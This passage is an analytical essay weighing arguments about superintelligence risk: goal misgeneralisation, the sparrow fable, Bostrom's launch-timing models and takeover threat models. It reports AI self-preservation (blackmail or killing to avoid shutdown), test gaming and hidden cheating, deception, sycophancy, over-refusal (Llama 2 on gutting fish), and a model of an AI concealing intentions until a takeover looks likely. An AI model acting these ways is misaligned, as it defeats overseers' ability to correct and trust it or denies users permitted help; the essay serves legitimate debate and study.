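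In the example with 1,000 goals, training might rule out 990 that lead to bad behaviour in the tests, leaving ten. If those ten are equally likely, the chance of getting the good one is 1 in 10, which is much better than 1 in 1,000 but still too low to risk a civilization on. The argument no longer assumes that builders choose blindly from all possible goals, but it does assume that training does not favour the good goal among those that pass.

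The birds could run into this problem while teaching a machine about nests. Suppose that every nest in its lessons has between two and eight stones. The correct sizes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so a machine that approved of two stones or any odd number of them would make no mistakes in the lessons, but it would also approve of nine. Adding nests of nine to the lessons would eliminate that rule. The machine could still approve of 2, 3 and every larger number that is divisible by neither 2 nor 3, and it would make no mistakes until it reached 25. Each new lesson helps, but the birds can never be sure from the lessons alone that they have eliminated every wrong rule.

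Something similar happened in a video game called CoinRun. *IABIED Book Review*, a January 2026 assessment of the book, describes how researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and usually missed it, because it had learned to go there rather than to look for the coin. The reviewer calls this a real example of the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and regrets that the book doesn't seem to mention it.

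The rest of the experiment is more encouraging. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that the researchers fixed the problem by moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training rounds. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new rounds, but the AI learned to go for the coin. Apparently the intended rule was simple enough for training to find once the easier, mistaken rule no longer worked.

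This would be harder with a machine that might take over the world, because the builders would have to know which situations to include. Researchers could move the coin in CoinRun, but builders can't test an AI by giving it real power over humanity. This is partly why Yudkowsky and Soares think there will be only one try. The AI in CoinRun couldn't resist retraining, but the *IABIED Book Review* adds that a capable machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist it, just as Biko's machine would have had a reason not to change its goal.

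### Evolution and upbringing

Yudkowsky and Soares often use human evolution to show how far goals can stray from training. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, but it gave them desires for sex, sweet food and company, which helped them do so at the time. Many people now use contraception, and sperm banks have never drawn crowds of donors, even though a donor could have hundreds of children.

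Yudkowsky used an online poll to test how much people care about spreading their genes. He asked people to imagine that a shady superbeing offers, for one dollar, to make a million children born next year each carry one of the buyer's chromosomes. In genetic terms, this would be like having tens of thousands of children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, only about 51 per cent accepted, and at a price of $10,000 the figure fell to 30 per cent. He and Soares warn against taking the result too seriously, since his followers are not typical and some people may simply have distrusted the superbeing. But hardly anyone would deny that people care about much besides spreading their genes.

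Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution is the wrong comparison. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, and critics had told them that their work would destroy the world. They point out that evolution can act on a brain only through genes, which contain very little of the brain's information and nothing of what it learns during life. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, adjusts all the network's internal numbers to improve its output. They think this is closer to how a person learns. You can predict quite reliably that someone raised in a culture where everybody thinks it is immoral to lend money at interest will think so too.

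This is a strong objection to relying on evolution alone, because it identifies a difference that ought to make goals easier to control. But the objection's own example is less reassuring than it looks. When the medieval Church condemned lending at interest, Christian bankers found ingenious ways around the ban. They had learned what they ought to say about interest, and many of them probably believed it, but they wanted other things as well. A child also starts with human feelings that upbringing can work on, whereas a network has to acquire whatever it has from training, although human writing may supply a good deal.

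The *IABIED Book Review* argues that the comparison with evolution still holds in one respect. Companies often train chatbots by first asking people to choose between pairs of answers, then using those choices to train a scoring system, and finally training the chatbot to get high scores. Evolution similarly gave us feelings of pleasure and pain, which we then learned from during our lives. If the scores only roughly match what people want, the chatbot could learn to pursue high scores instead of what people want. But companies can watch what the chatbot does and correct the scoring, whereas evolution had no foresight.

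### Alien drives or human ones?

If current methods tend to produce strange goals, we might expect to see signs of them in current AI systems. Most chatbots are helpful most of the time. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this tells us little, because a system with odd drives that happened to coincide with helpfulness would behave in the same way. They think we should look at unusual situations, and they list six kinds of bad behaviour:

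- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a fictional scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models from several companies chose, or at least acted out choosing, to kill a human rather than undergo an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked to write computer programs, sometimes just returned the answers that the tests expected. One user said that it apologized when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
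- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users in delusions, sometimes with terrible results.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues say that it supports the opposite conclusion, because humans do everything on the list. Hitler was human, and so are blackmailers, cheats and flatterers. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic.

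They are right that the list contains nothing very alien. But a system that learned to write from humans would tend to misbehave in human ways whatever its motives, so its behaviour does not reveal them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point against the optimists, saying that a chatbot's friendly words are poor evidence because it learned to imitate people. Its unfriendly words must then be poor evidence too, since a chatbot that calls itself MechaHitler may be repeating something from the internet.

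The same page has other examples that fit the idea of alien drives better. Two chatbots left to talk to each other can drift into strange gibberish. GPT-5 sometimes writes awful prose that other AI systems judge to be delightful. An AI playing the block-building game Minecraft repeatedly walled players into a small box to protect them from threats. People can also get models to ignore their rules by typing in bizarre text. Barnett and colleagues reply to this last example that we have no reason to expect a superintelligence to live among people who choose its inputs to confuse it. That reply doesn't explain the gibberish or the box. These cases show that AI systems are odd, but an odd mind need not have dangerous goals. For example, an AI that walls people in for their own safety may have a human aim and poor judgement.

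Barnett and colleagues also object to the way Yudkowsky and Soares reason about hidden motives. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everyone. Many possible goals would lead someone to share cookies, and most of them might not be generous, but nobody concludes that she is probably a poisoner, because there is no evidence of it. Similarly, they say, millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and we rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everybody.

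The comparison is fair as an objection to counting motives. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about people, who have brains much like ours and usually don't poison their colleagues. We know far less about how an AI's behaviour arises. The daily evidence that AI systems are harmless is real evidence about systems like today's, but weaker evidence about a machine that could get away with killing everybody, because Byrnes's clever machine would produce the same record until it could. Barnett and colleagues think that a theory compatible with any record can't be tested, and they also complain that the book offers parables instead of data.

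They also make an argument that does not depend on whether machines have strange minds. Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, superintelligent machines with human-like morals should be too. That may be true, but it would matter a good deal which humans the machines resembled. People reject many goals that other people hold, and a powerful machine that really was like Hitler would be a catastrophe even though it was not alien.

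### Does learning to be good in one way help with the others?

The cases of delusion bear on whether a mind that knows what is right will do it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chatbots, when asked, readily say that encouraging a psychotic person's beliefs is harmful, but in long conversations they do it anyway. They call this early evidence that knowing about friendliness does not guarantee friendly behaviour. It is a real-life version of Häggström's machine, which agrees that killing people is bad and asks why it should care. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a chatbot six hours into a conversation may instead have lost track of what it would have said at the start. People show a similar gap when they give good advice about diets and fail to follow it when tired.

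Other evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues on what they call emergent misalignment. According to Yudkowsky and Soares in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, the researchers trained language models to do one bad thing, writing flawed computer code. The models then also declared themselves Nazis and behaved badly in other ways unrelated to code.

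Yudkowsky and Soares count this result as mildly good news, though it sounds alarming. If bad behaviour of one kind brings other kinds with it, then training a model to behave well in one respect might make it behave well in many others, and its builders would not have to train each good behaviour separately. That would weaken the counting argument, because most of the possible mixtures of good and bad goals would be unlikely to arise. The result also gives some support to Barnett and colleagues, since a model that goes from careless code to Nazism seems to have picked up a human idea of what a villain is like.

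A modest amount of extra training can determine whether the same kind of model is fairly well behaved or openly vicious. This fits the orthogonality thesis, since the model's general abilities do not fix its values. Similarly, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed freely, but the finished version behaved roughly in line with other models. In the experiment, though, the model's values did not vary independently of one another, as they could if every combination were equally easy to produce. Bostrom's thesis allows for this because it is only about which minds are possible.

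Claude Opus 4 offers little support for Railton's hypothesis that greater ability tends to bring ethical sensitivity. Anthropic found that extreme actions, such as blackmailing people who seemed about to shut the model down, were rare in the finished version and hard to elicit, but still more common than in earlier models. This is only one comparison, and Anthropic elicited the behaviour in contrived situations, so it would be unwise to infer that cleverer models are generally worse. But it is a reason not to expect each new model to be kinder than the last without deliberate work.

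Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons for doubting that emergent misalignment is good news about superintelligence. One is that a model may have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it. Current models can take on many characters, and training may only change which character they play. The other is that the concept itself may be slightly wrong, and a superintelligence that pursued it single-mindedly could do great harm. A model might, for example, care too much about agreeing with everybody else. They mention a test in which Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain the best way to gut a fish, on the grounds that this was not an appropriate or ethical activity. Most people would call that a mistake, though some vegetarians might disagree.

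## What does the sparrow fable argue, and when is preparing first worth the delay?

A machine that behaves well in tests may still have the wrong goals, so its builders might be wise to learn how to control such machines before they make a powerful one. Scronkfinkle gives similar advice in Bostrom's fable, but the other sparrows reply only that finding an owl egg will be hard enough.

Their reply makes some sense, since any time spent on taming will be wasted if they never find an egg. But this is a reason to put the work off only if they can do it between finding the egg and having to live with a grown owl. Scronkfinkle evidently doubts that they can.

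### The case for taming first

Scronkfinkle's full argument would be that an owl could do the sparrows a great deal of good, that they could not undo the harm if it turned on them, and that learning to tame an owl would take them longer than getting one. If all this is true, they should start on the taming early enough to finish before the owl is strong.

The case for preparing first depends on owls being useful. If they weren't much use, the sparrows could do without one, and nobody would need to study taming. But their usefulness is also a reason not to wait, because the better life with an owl would be, the more the sparrows lose each year without one. That loss is easy to overlook in the fable, where the sparrows mostly look forward to more leisure.

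The fable's claim about harm must be stronger than that owls are dangerous. Steam boilers were dangerous, and engineers learned to make them safer partly by studying the ones that blew up. The sparrows cannot learn this way if the first bad owl eats the whole flock. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the same view about AI, that people will have only one try. If the owl grew slowly, though, the sparrows might see signs of trouble while they could still push it out of the nest.

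The claim about time compares how long the sparrows need to learn taming with how long they need to find an egg, and nobody has measured either. Suppose taming takes ten years to learn and an egg takes three to find. If the sparrows start both jobs today, the egg will arrive seven years too soon, so they will have to delay the search. If taming takes only two years, they can start both today without any delay. So following Scronkfinkle's advice delays the sparrows only if they are likely to find an egg before they learn taming.

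The argument also depends on sparrows being able to tame owls. If they can't, waiting will not help, and they should give up on owning one. They must be able to make progress on taming before they have an owl to practise on, which many people doubt in the case of AI. Finally, they must be able to decide as a single flock. If a neighbouring flock is also hunting for eggs, cautious sparrows may end up living beside that flock's untamed owl.

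Bostrom left the story unfinished, probably wisely. If the owl had eaten the flock, readers could have objected that he had simply decided the matter. If the owl had turned out gentle, the sparrows might still have been foolish, just as people who drive home drunk are foolish even when they arrive safely. Without an ending, readers have to judge the flock's decision by what the sparrows know when they make it, and people deciding about AI are in the same position. But the missing ending also hides what the flock would lose by taking Scronkfinkle's advice, such as the years sparrows would spend waiting for the research to finish.

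### The price of waiting

Suppose we add a hawk to Bostrom's story. It takes one sparrow a day from a flock of 14,600, and a tame owl would drive it away for good. If the sparrows fetch an owl now, there is a 20 per cent chance that it will eat them all, so on average 11,680 will survive. If they study taming for a year first, they can cut that risk to 18 per cent, but the hawk will take 365 of them in the meantime. Of the remaining 14,235, an average of 11,673 will survive, almost the same number as without the delay.

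Whether the flock should prepare first depends on how risky the owl is to begin with. If a year's study cut the risk from 50 per cent to 45, the average number of survivors would rise from 7,300 to about 7,830, and the flock should listen to Scronkfinkle. If it cut the risk from 5 per cent to 4.5, the average would fall from 13,870 to about 13,590. Study removes a tenth of the risk in both cases, but when the risk is small, that saves fewer birds on average than the hawk takes in the year.

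Twelve years after the fable, Bostrom argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that humans are in much the same position as this flock. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. It might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient can expect to live only a few more months. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers have used, because anyone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

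His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live about another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, compared with 40 for never launching. Launching therefore gives more years as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent.

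This figure depends largely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The figure also assumes that a year of life in the thirtieth century is worth as much as next year. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, as Bostrom assumes in some later calculations, the same formula puts the limit at about 44 per cent. When a critic called the 1,400 years arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point.

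He does not claim that a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Under the simple model, accepting and refusing the flip are equally good, so the model leaves out something most people care about.

### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long people should wait while researchers make the launch safer. He uses the same reasoning as in the example of the hawk, but counts years of life instead of survivors. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

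(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, then *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives a launch risk of 19 per cent. Under Bostrom's model, people should wait eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent, they should wait 9.4 years, which raises their life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. Even after the longer wait, they launch with nearly one chance in five that everyone will die.

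The answers change as he adds assumptions. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and in every case research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year.

| What the model takes into account | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| People value each year 3% less than the one before | wait 2.6 years | wait 11.3 years | wait 15.8 years |
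| Life after launch is twice as good | launch at once | wait 6.7 years | wait 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | wait 1.1 years | wait 8.4 years | wait 12.5 years |

A long wait makes sense when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research moves very fast, a short wait is enough. If it makes almost no progress, people gain little by waiting and should usually launch at once or, if the risk is high enough, never. Scronkfinkle's advice to prepare first is therefore best for a flock that learns slowly but reliably and faces a very dangerous owl.

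People as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could use Bostrom's model to defend a long delay. If the risk starts at 99 per cent, the best choice in the simplest version is to wait about 16 years when research removes a tenth of the risk each year, about 35 years when it removes a hundredth, and for ever when it removes none. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom over timing could therefore be about the size of the risk and how quickly research can reduce it.

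A reader who reproduced the calculations found one mistake in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. For a 95 per cent risk that shrinks by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.4. Bostrom had already advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which is sensible because nobody knows the starting risk or how fast it would fall.

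### Swift to harbour

The models so far assume that people could launch a superintelligence today and that researchers always learn at the same speed, but Bostrom then drops both assumptions. He separates the years before anyone has a system capable of becoming a superintelligence from any pause people choose once they have one. He expects safety research to speed up when the pause begins, because researchers can then examine the actual system, test it under restrictions and use it to help with their work. Progress might be very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about another year. It would then slow as researchers ran out of easier problems.

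Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or a few years once the system exists. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is also best to reach that stage sooner than we otherwise would. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since worry about the final stage does not require moving slowly through the earlier ones.

This advice depends heavily on his estimate of when researchers learn fastest, which he supports with reasons but no measurements. If they learned just as well before reaching the harbour, there would be less reason to hurry there, although 170,000 people would still be dying every day.

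Bostrom also considers a case where people don't know how risky the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone therefore passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20 per cent chance passes eight times out of ten. The tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish these two. They still help, because people can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after a run of failures. He adds that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

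He is much less confident about pauses in practice. If governments imposed one too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one they needed. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. Or the pause might never end. He is most favourable to a pause by a single company that is ahead of its rivals, because it would end by itself when they caught up. But he thinks any lead the front-runner has is only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his models.

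The reader who corrected the table also worried that people who followed the model would never launch. If they work out today that they should wait three years, the people alive next year might work out that they should wait three more. This does not happen in the simple model, because a year of research will have lowered the risk, so next year's answer will be two years. But Bostrom thinks people might keep postponing the launch for reasons outside the model. He mentions a swimmer who keeps failing to get into cold water, and suggests that if the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons for waiting.

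### Whose lives count?

All these calculations take a *person-affecting* view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* view also considers the people who might live in the future. A hawk that takes one bird in forty each year need not threaten the flock's survival, because new sparrows hatch, but an owl that eats every sparrow ends the flock. A sparrow that cares mainly about the flock's future will therefore worry much more about the owl than about the hawk.

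Suppose we care only about whether humanity has a long future. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that something other than superintelligence will wipe us out, and that a successful superintelligence would remove that danger. As before, the risk from launching starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year. We should then wait until it has fallen below 1 per cent, which takes about 29 years. In Bostrom's simple model, the best delay is eight months, because that calculation makes the same assumptions about the machine but counts different people.

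Few people are as single-minded as either calculation assumes. The reader who found the mistake in the table also considered people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With the same risk, their recommended wait would increase from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6. They would still expect to live about another thousand years. A little concern for future generations therefore makes the recommended wait much longer.

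But the tenth is an average, and a case for delay has to account for the people who would lose everything. In Bostrom's model, about a quarter of the people alive today would die during an 11-year wait, most of them presumably old or ill. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, and that anyone who gives priority to the worst off should therefore favour shorter waits.

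Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that Bostrom still believes premature superintelligence could well kill everyone. He is upset that Bostrom published the calculation for existing people and left the other one for later, even though a misaligned machine might destroy everything first. Häggström expects Bostrom to answer critics by saying that these are only the results of a particular assumption, not his recommendations. He calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, which is also what Gyges accuses Yudkowsky of using.

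Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He suspects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he would not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban.

This seems to me the most important omission in the paper. The heart patient decides whether to have the operation, and nobody else dies if it goes wrong. Replying to a similar complaint under the forum version, Bostrom said that one can work out how a choice would affect people without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but the comparison with surgery also makes the gamble sound like an ordinary medical decision, even though operating on a whole town without consent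 would be a crime, however good the odds.

The researcher Jan Kulveit complained that the calculation ignores much of what existing people want, such as for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people want these things. He said that concern for children favours a longer wait and concern for parents a shorter one, and that he had left the wish for the world not to end for possible later work. That wish is harder to set aside than he suggests, because the existing people whose interests he is counting have it.

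Another commenter, habryka, called the person-affecting view sociopathic if it is meant to guide a whole society. Under that view, he said, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia, and that they run up debts for future generations to pay. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out as long as everyone now alive lives out their days happily. He was right about that difference, but the charge of sociopathy is too harsh. Many people think that never being born is no loss to a possible person or anyone else, and some of them devote their lives to helping others.

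Other readers thought the model left out too many outcomes. One feared that superintelligence would obey a few powerful people and everyone else would live in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. Another pointed out that only billionaires might get the 1,400 years. Several asked why Bostrom had not considered cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He replied that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would lengthen the best wait, but that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and research on ageing has been slow. He did not estimate the chance that either would succeed, though he admits in the paper that a medical breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably.

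Kulveit expected people to remember the surgery and forget the assumptions, which Bostrom said was plausible. This soon happened when Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, summarized the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026), under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". In the next line, he allowed that a pause near the end might make sense but called it risky. He didn't mention, there or in the opening of his summary, that the calculation leaves out people not yet born.

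### The dragon and the owl

Long before he wrote about sparrows, Bostrom wrote about the deaths that happen while people wait. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, Bostrom (2005) imagined a planet ruled by a dragon that made people deliver ten thousand men and women to it every evening. The story is about ageing, which we have mostly learned to accept. In an abstract for the fable, Bostrom says that resignation made sense when nobody could do anything about ageing, but that scientists can now identify research that might lead to ways of slowing it.

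Fight Aging!'s *The Fable Of The Dragon-Tyrant*, a post on a blog that campaigns for longer lives, draws the moral that every year of delay means another fifty million deaths. The sparrow fable leaves out deaths during a delay. The dragon is already eating ten thousand people a day, so anyone who asks for more time must justify those deaths, whereas the owl will eat no one unless the sparrows bring it home, which leaves those in a hurry to justify the risk. By Bostrom's 2026 figure, about 170,000 people die in the real world each day, seventeen times as many as the dragon eats.

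Readers of the paper disagreed about whether delaying AI kills people. One said that a pause would do grave harm to billions of living people by holding back medicine. Another replied that those people would miss a benefit rather than be harmed by anyone, because nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before finding a cure. The first reader compared a government that forbids the research to someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. The comparison has some force, since forbidding a cure is worse than failing to look for one. But a government may stop a surgeon whose operation might kill everybody in the hospital, without being responsible for the patient's illness.

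The two fables support opposite advice only if the same project would both kill the dragon and hatch the owl. Medical research could target ageing without creating superintelligence, and the case for hurrying it is much simpler. Bostrom's 2026 argument also depends on the claim that people alive today have little hope of beating ageing in time without superintelligence.

Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), a magazine article, describes the paper as "a striking evolution in his thinking" since his 2014 book. Bostrom's emphasis has changed, but he has long held both concerns. In 2003 he showed that if we count all the people who might ever live, even a very long delay can in theory be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. The new paper does not withdraw that result. It considers what would be best for a different group of people, and Bostrom told his critics that he would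 not endorse that group's interests as the only ones that matter. He has not reversed the fable on this point, because someone who cares about future generations could accept all his arithmetic and still agree with Scronkfinkle that preparation should come first.

Bostrom's advice about the order of the work has changed more. Scronkfinkle wanted the sparrows to learn taming before they looked for an egg. Bostrom now thinks it may be best to fetch the egg quickly and do some of the most useful work while the owl is still in a cage. He would still give some flocks this advice even if every unhatched sparrow counted, as long as sparrows learn much faster with an owl in front of them and the cage holds.

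## Can anyone learn to control something that does not exist yet?

In Bostrom's fable, a few sparrows stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, but find it very hard without an owl to practise on. People who want to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it have the same difficulty. Whatever they learn in advance has to come from theory or weaker machines, and it may not apply to superintelligence. One way around this is Bostrom's 2026 advice to do much of the safety work once a powerful system exists. Some critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argue more generally that the flock would learn best by raising an owl and correcting its behaviour as it grew.

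### Learning by building

Barnett and colleagues argue that engineers made cars, planes and most other technologies safe the way they did steam boilers, by changing the next version whenever something went wrong. The first cars, for example, were built without seat belts.

Barnett and colleagues expect people to survive AI's failures too, because they think its power will grow gradually. They compare a moderately powerful AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not easily take over the world. Such an AI could resist control in some circumstances but not others, so people would have time to see what was going wrong. They also imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation cleverer than the last. The enhanced humans would eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people would have many generations to notice problems and adjust the method.

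Microsoft is a more comforting example than it should be, because it consists of people, most of whom would refuse to help it wipe out humanity. An AI with the same power might contain nobody who could refuse. The example still shows that something can be very powerful without being unstoppable.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that OpenAI's language models became dramatically easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone discovering a "solution to AI alignment". OpenAI released the models, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. This is good evidence that the method works on systems of this kind. But some of the improvement came from the models becoming more capable, since GPT-1 could hardly follow an instruction at all, and a clever machine with bad goals would understand instructions too. OpenAI could also retrain each model whenever it liked, and Yudkowsky and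 Soares expect that to change.

Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes a more careful case in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). His main complaint is that the book is too "binary". Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies do not understand AI systems because they grow them instead of crafting them. Barak replies that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either, with its tens of millions of lines of code written over decades. People keep finding unknown security holes in it, but they can still use and change it.

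He thinks the line between today's AI and superintelligence is also blurred. AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, so they will overtake us in different skills at different times. He expects noticeable gaps between an AI that matches the best human hacker, one that matches the best team of hackers, and one that matches the most capable government. At each stage, people will also have AI to help them with defense and research.

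Barak does not think AI will be safe by default. If the people trying to make it safe fail, he expects the harm to grow with each generation of systems, with many bad outcomes well before any that could cause extinction. He accepts that people might explain these failures away. In that case, he says, we would have "had many shots and missed them all", rather than missed our only one.

### A single try

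Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important failures will come too late to learn from. They say the greatest difficulty in making superintelligence safe is the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us or to stop us changing its goals, and "after", when it could do both. By then, whatever method its builders used to give it good goals must already have worked. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal."

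They compare AI to a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground as much as they like, but space is never quite like the test chamber, and they usually can't reach the probe to repair it after launch. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* finds the book's core argument much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim, but gives a fair account of why AI might be similar. Developers will probably train an AI only where it cannot cause a disaster, so its good behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do later, as with the AI that painted the barn.

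Barnett and colleagues ask why we should expect a sharp line between before and after. In a reply to Barak, Yudkowsky says the argument does not need one. Before, people can observe their failures and learn from them, but after, "failure kills the observer". He says that moving smoothly from one to the other "does not change the need to generalize across them".

He is right about the logic. The ice on a lake may thin so gradually that nobody could mark where it becomes unsafe, and a walker who keeps going will still fall through. Barak claims that the ice will crack loudly first, and gradual thinning does not settle whether it will.

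The book also compares AI to nuclear reactors, which are hard to make safe partly because of a narrow margin for error. Each neutron that splits an atom must lead, on average, to almost exactly one more that does the same. If a million neutrons start a chain reaction and each group is 99 per cent as large as the one before, only about 43 will be left after a thousand steps. If each group is instead 101 per cent as large, there will be about 21 billion. A small, smooth change in the reactor can thus have an enormous effect. One commenter under Barak's post thinks AI is similar, and that there is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI might try to escape human control and have a middling chance of success. He could not imagine an AI that would kill us all only if we failed to align it three times in a row.

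Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mention the ones that worked. Engineers have crossed this threshold safely on the first attempt. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons in smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a chain reaction. They used these measurements to predict how large a pile would have to be to sustain one, and the full-sized reactor behaved much as they expected. So people can learn to control something dangerous before it exists, by practising on versions too small to be dangerous and having a good theory of what changes with size.

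Fermi had a great advantage, though, because uranium cannot deliberately behave well in small piles to get someone to put it in a large one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also compare the problem to computer security, where designers face intelligent opponents who look for flaws in their work. A superintelligence would be such an opponent if it had goals that its makers would want to change.

According to the *IABIED Book Review*, another critic thinks all these comparisons are misleading because neural networks are unlike rockets and secure computer systems. Swapping a rocket's fuel tank with one of its fins would destroy it, but engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can also add or remove particular abilities by adjusting the numbers inside a model, and larger models often cope better with damage than small ones. These differences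 are real and suggest that a small mistake in building an AI need not ruin it. But a model that keeps its abilities when engineers rearrange its layers might keep a bad goal just as reliably.

### Would slow growth help?

In an appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that AI might improve slowly. They imagine people trying to enslave unfriendly dragons, and argue that it would hardly matter how quickly the dragons grew up, because once fully grown they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you".

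Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether they would be easier to make safe if they grew slowly. That is true, but the story is meant to show that extra time is not enough by itself. A better objection is that the story assumes the dragons are unfriendly from the start, that nothing their owners learn while they are small makes them any friendlier, and that they trust one another enough to act together. If a young dragon burned down a shed, its owners might learn from it and raise the next one differently. Slow growth would help to the extent that small dragons' misbehavior showed what large ones would do.

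Barak finds it very unlikely that AI systems would never give themselves away. One of his readers had quoted a comparison between testing an AI and asking a co-worker called Bob to pretend to be the dictator of a town, then making him the real dictator of a country. Barak replies that there would be many Bobs, who would start as interns, be promoted to senior jobs and management, and perhaps run a town and then a province. All of them would have to hide their true intentions perfectly, even though they still made mistakes at everything else.

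This is a strong point about systems that make many mistakes, but it is less reassuring about a system that can judge when a betrayal would succeed. A commenter showed this with a simple model. An AI's chance of taking over the world, if it tried, rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when it puts that chance at 23 per cent or more. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and tries on the next, so its behaviour changes suddenly even though its ability has grown steadily.

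The commenter then suggested that a very cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five percentage points. The AI would then make its attempt on day 18, with a real chance of 18 per cent, and the company would probably defeat it and have a failed takeover to study. But nobody knows whether a real AI would follow a rule like this or where its threshold would be, and it might be impossible to read the AI's estimate of its own chances. If the AI waited until it was 99 per cent sure, the same trick would provoke an attempt with a 94 per cent chance of success.

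Barak objected that this AI seems to care about nothing except taking over, and that several companies would be running many copies of it, some of which would act too early. If each of 100 copies had a 5 per cent chance of giving itself away, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99 per cent. But that calculation assumes that the copies err independently, and copies of the same model have had the same training, so they may well all make the same choice.

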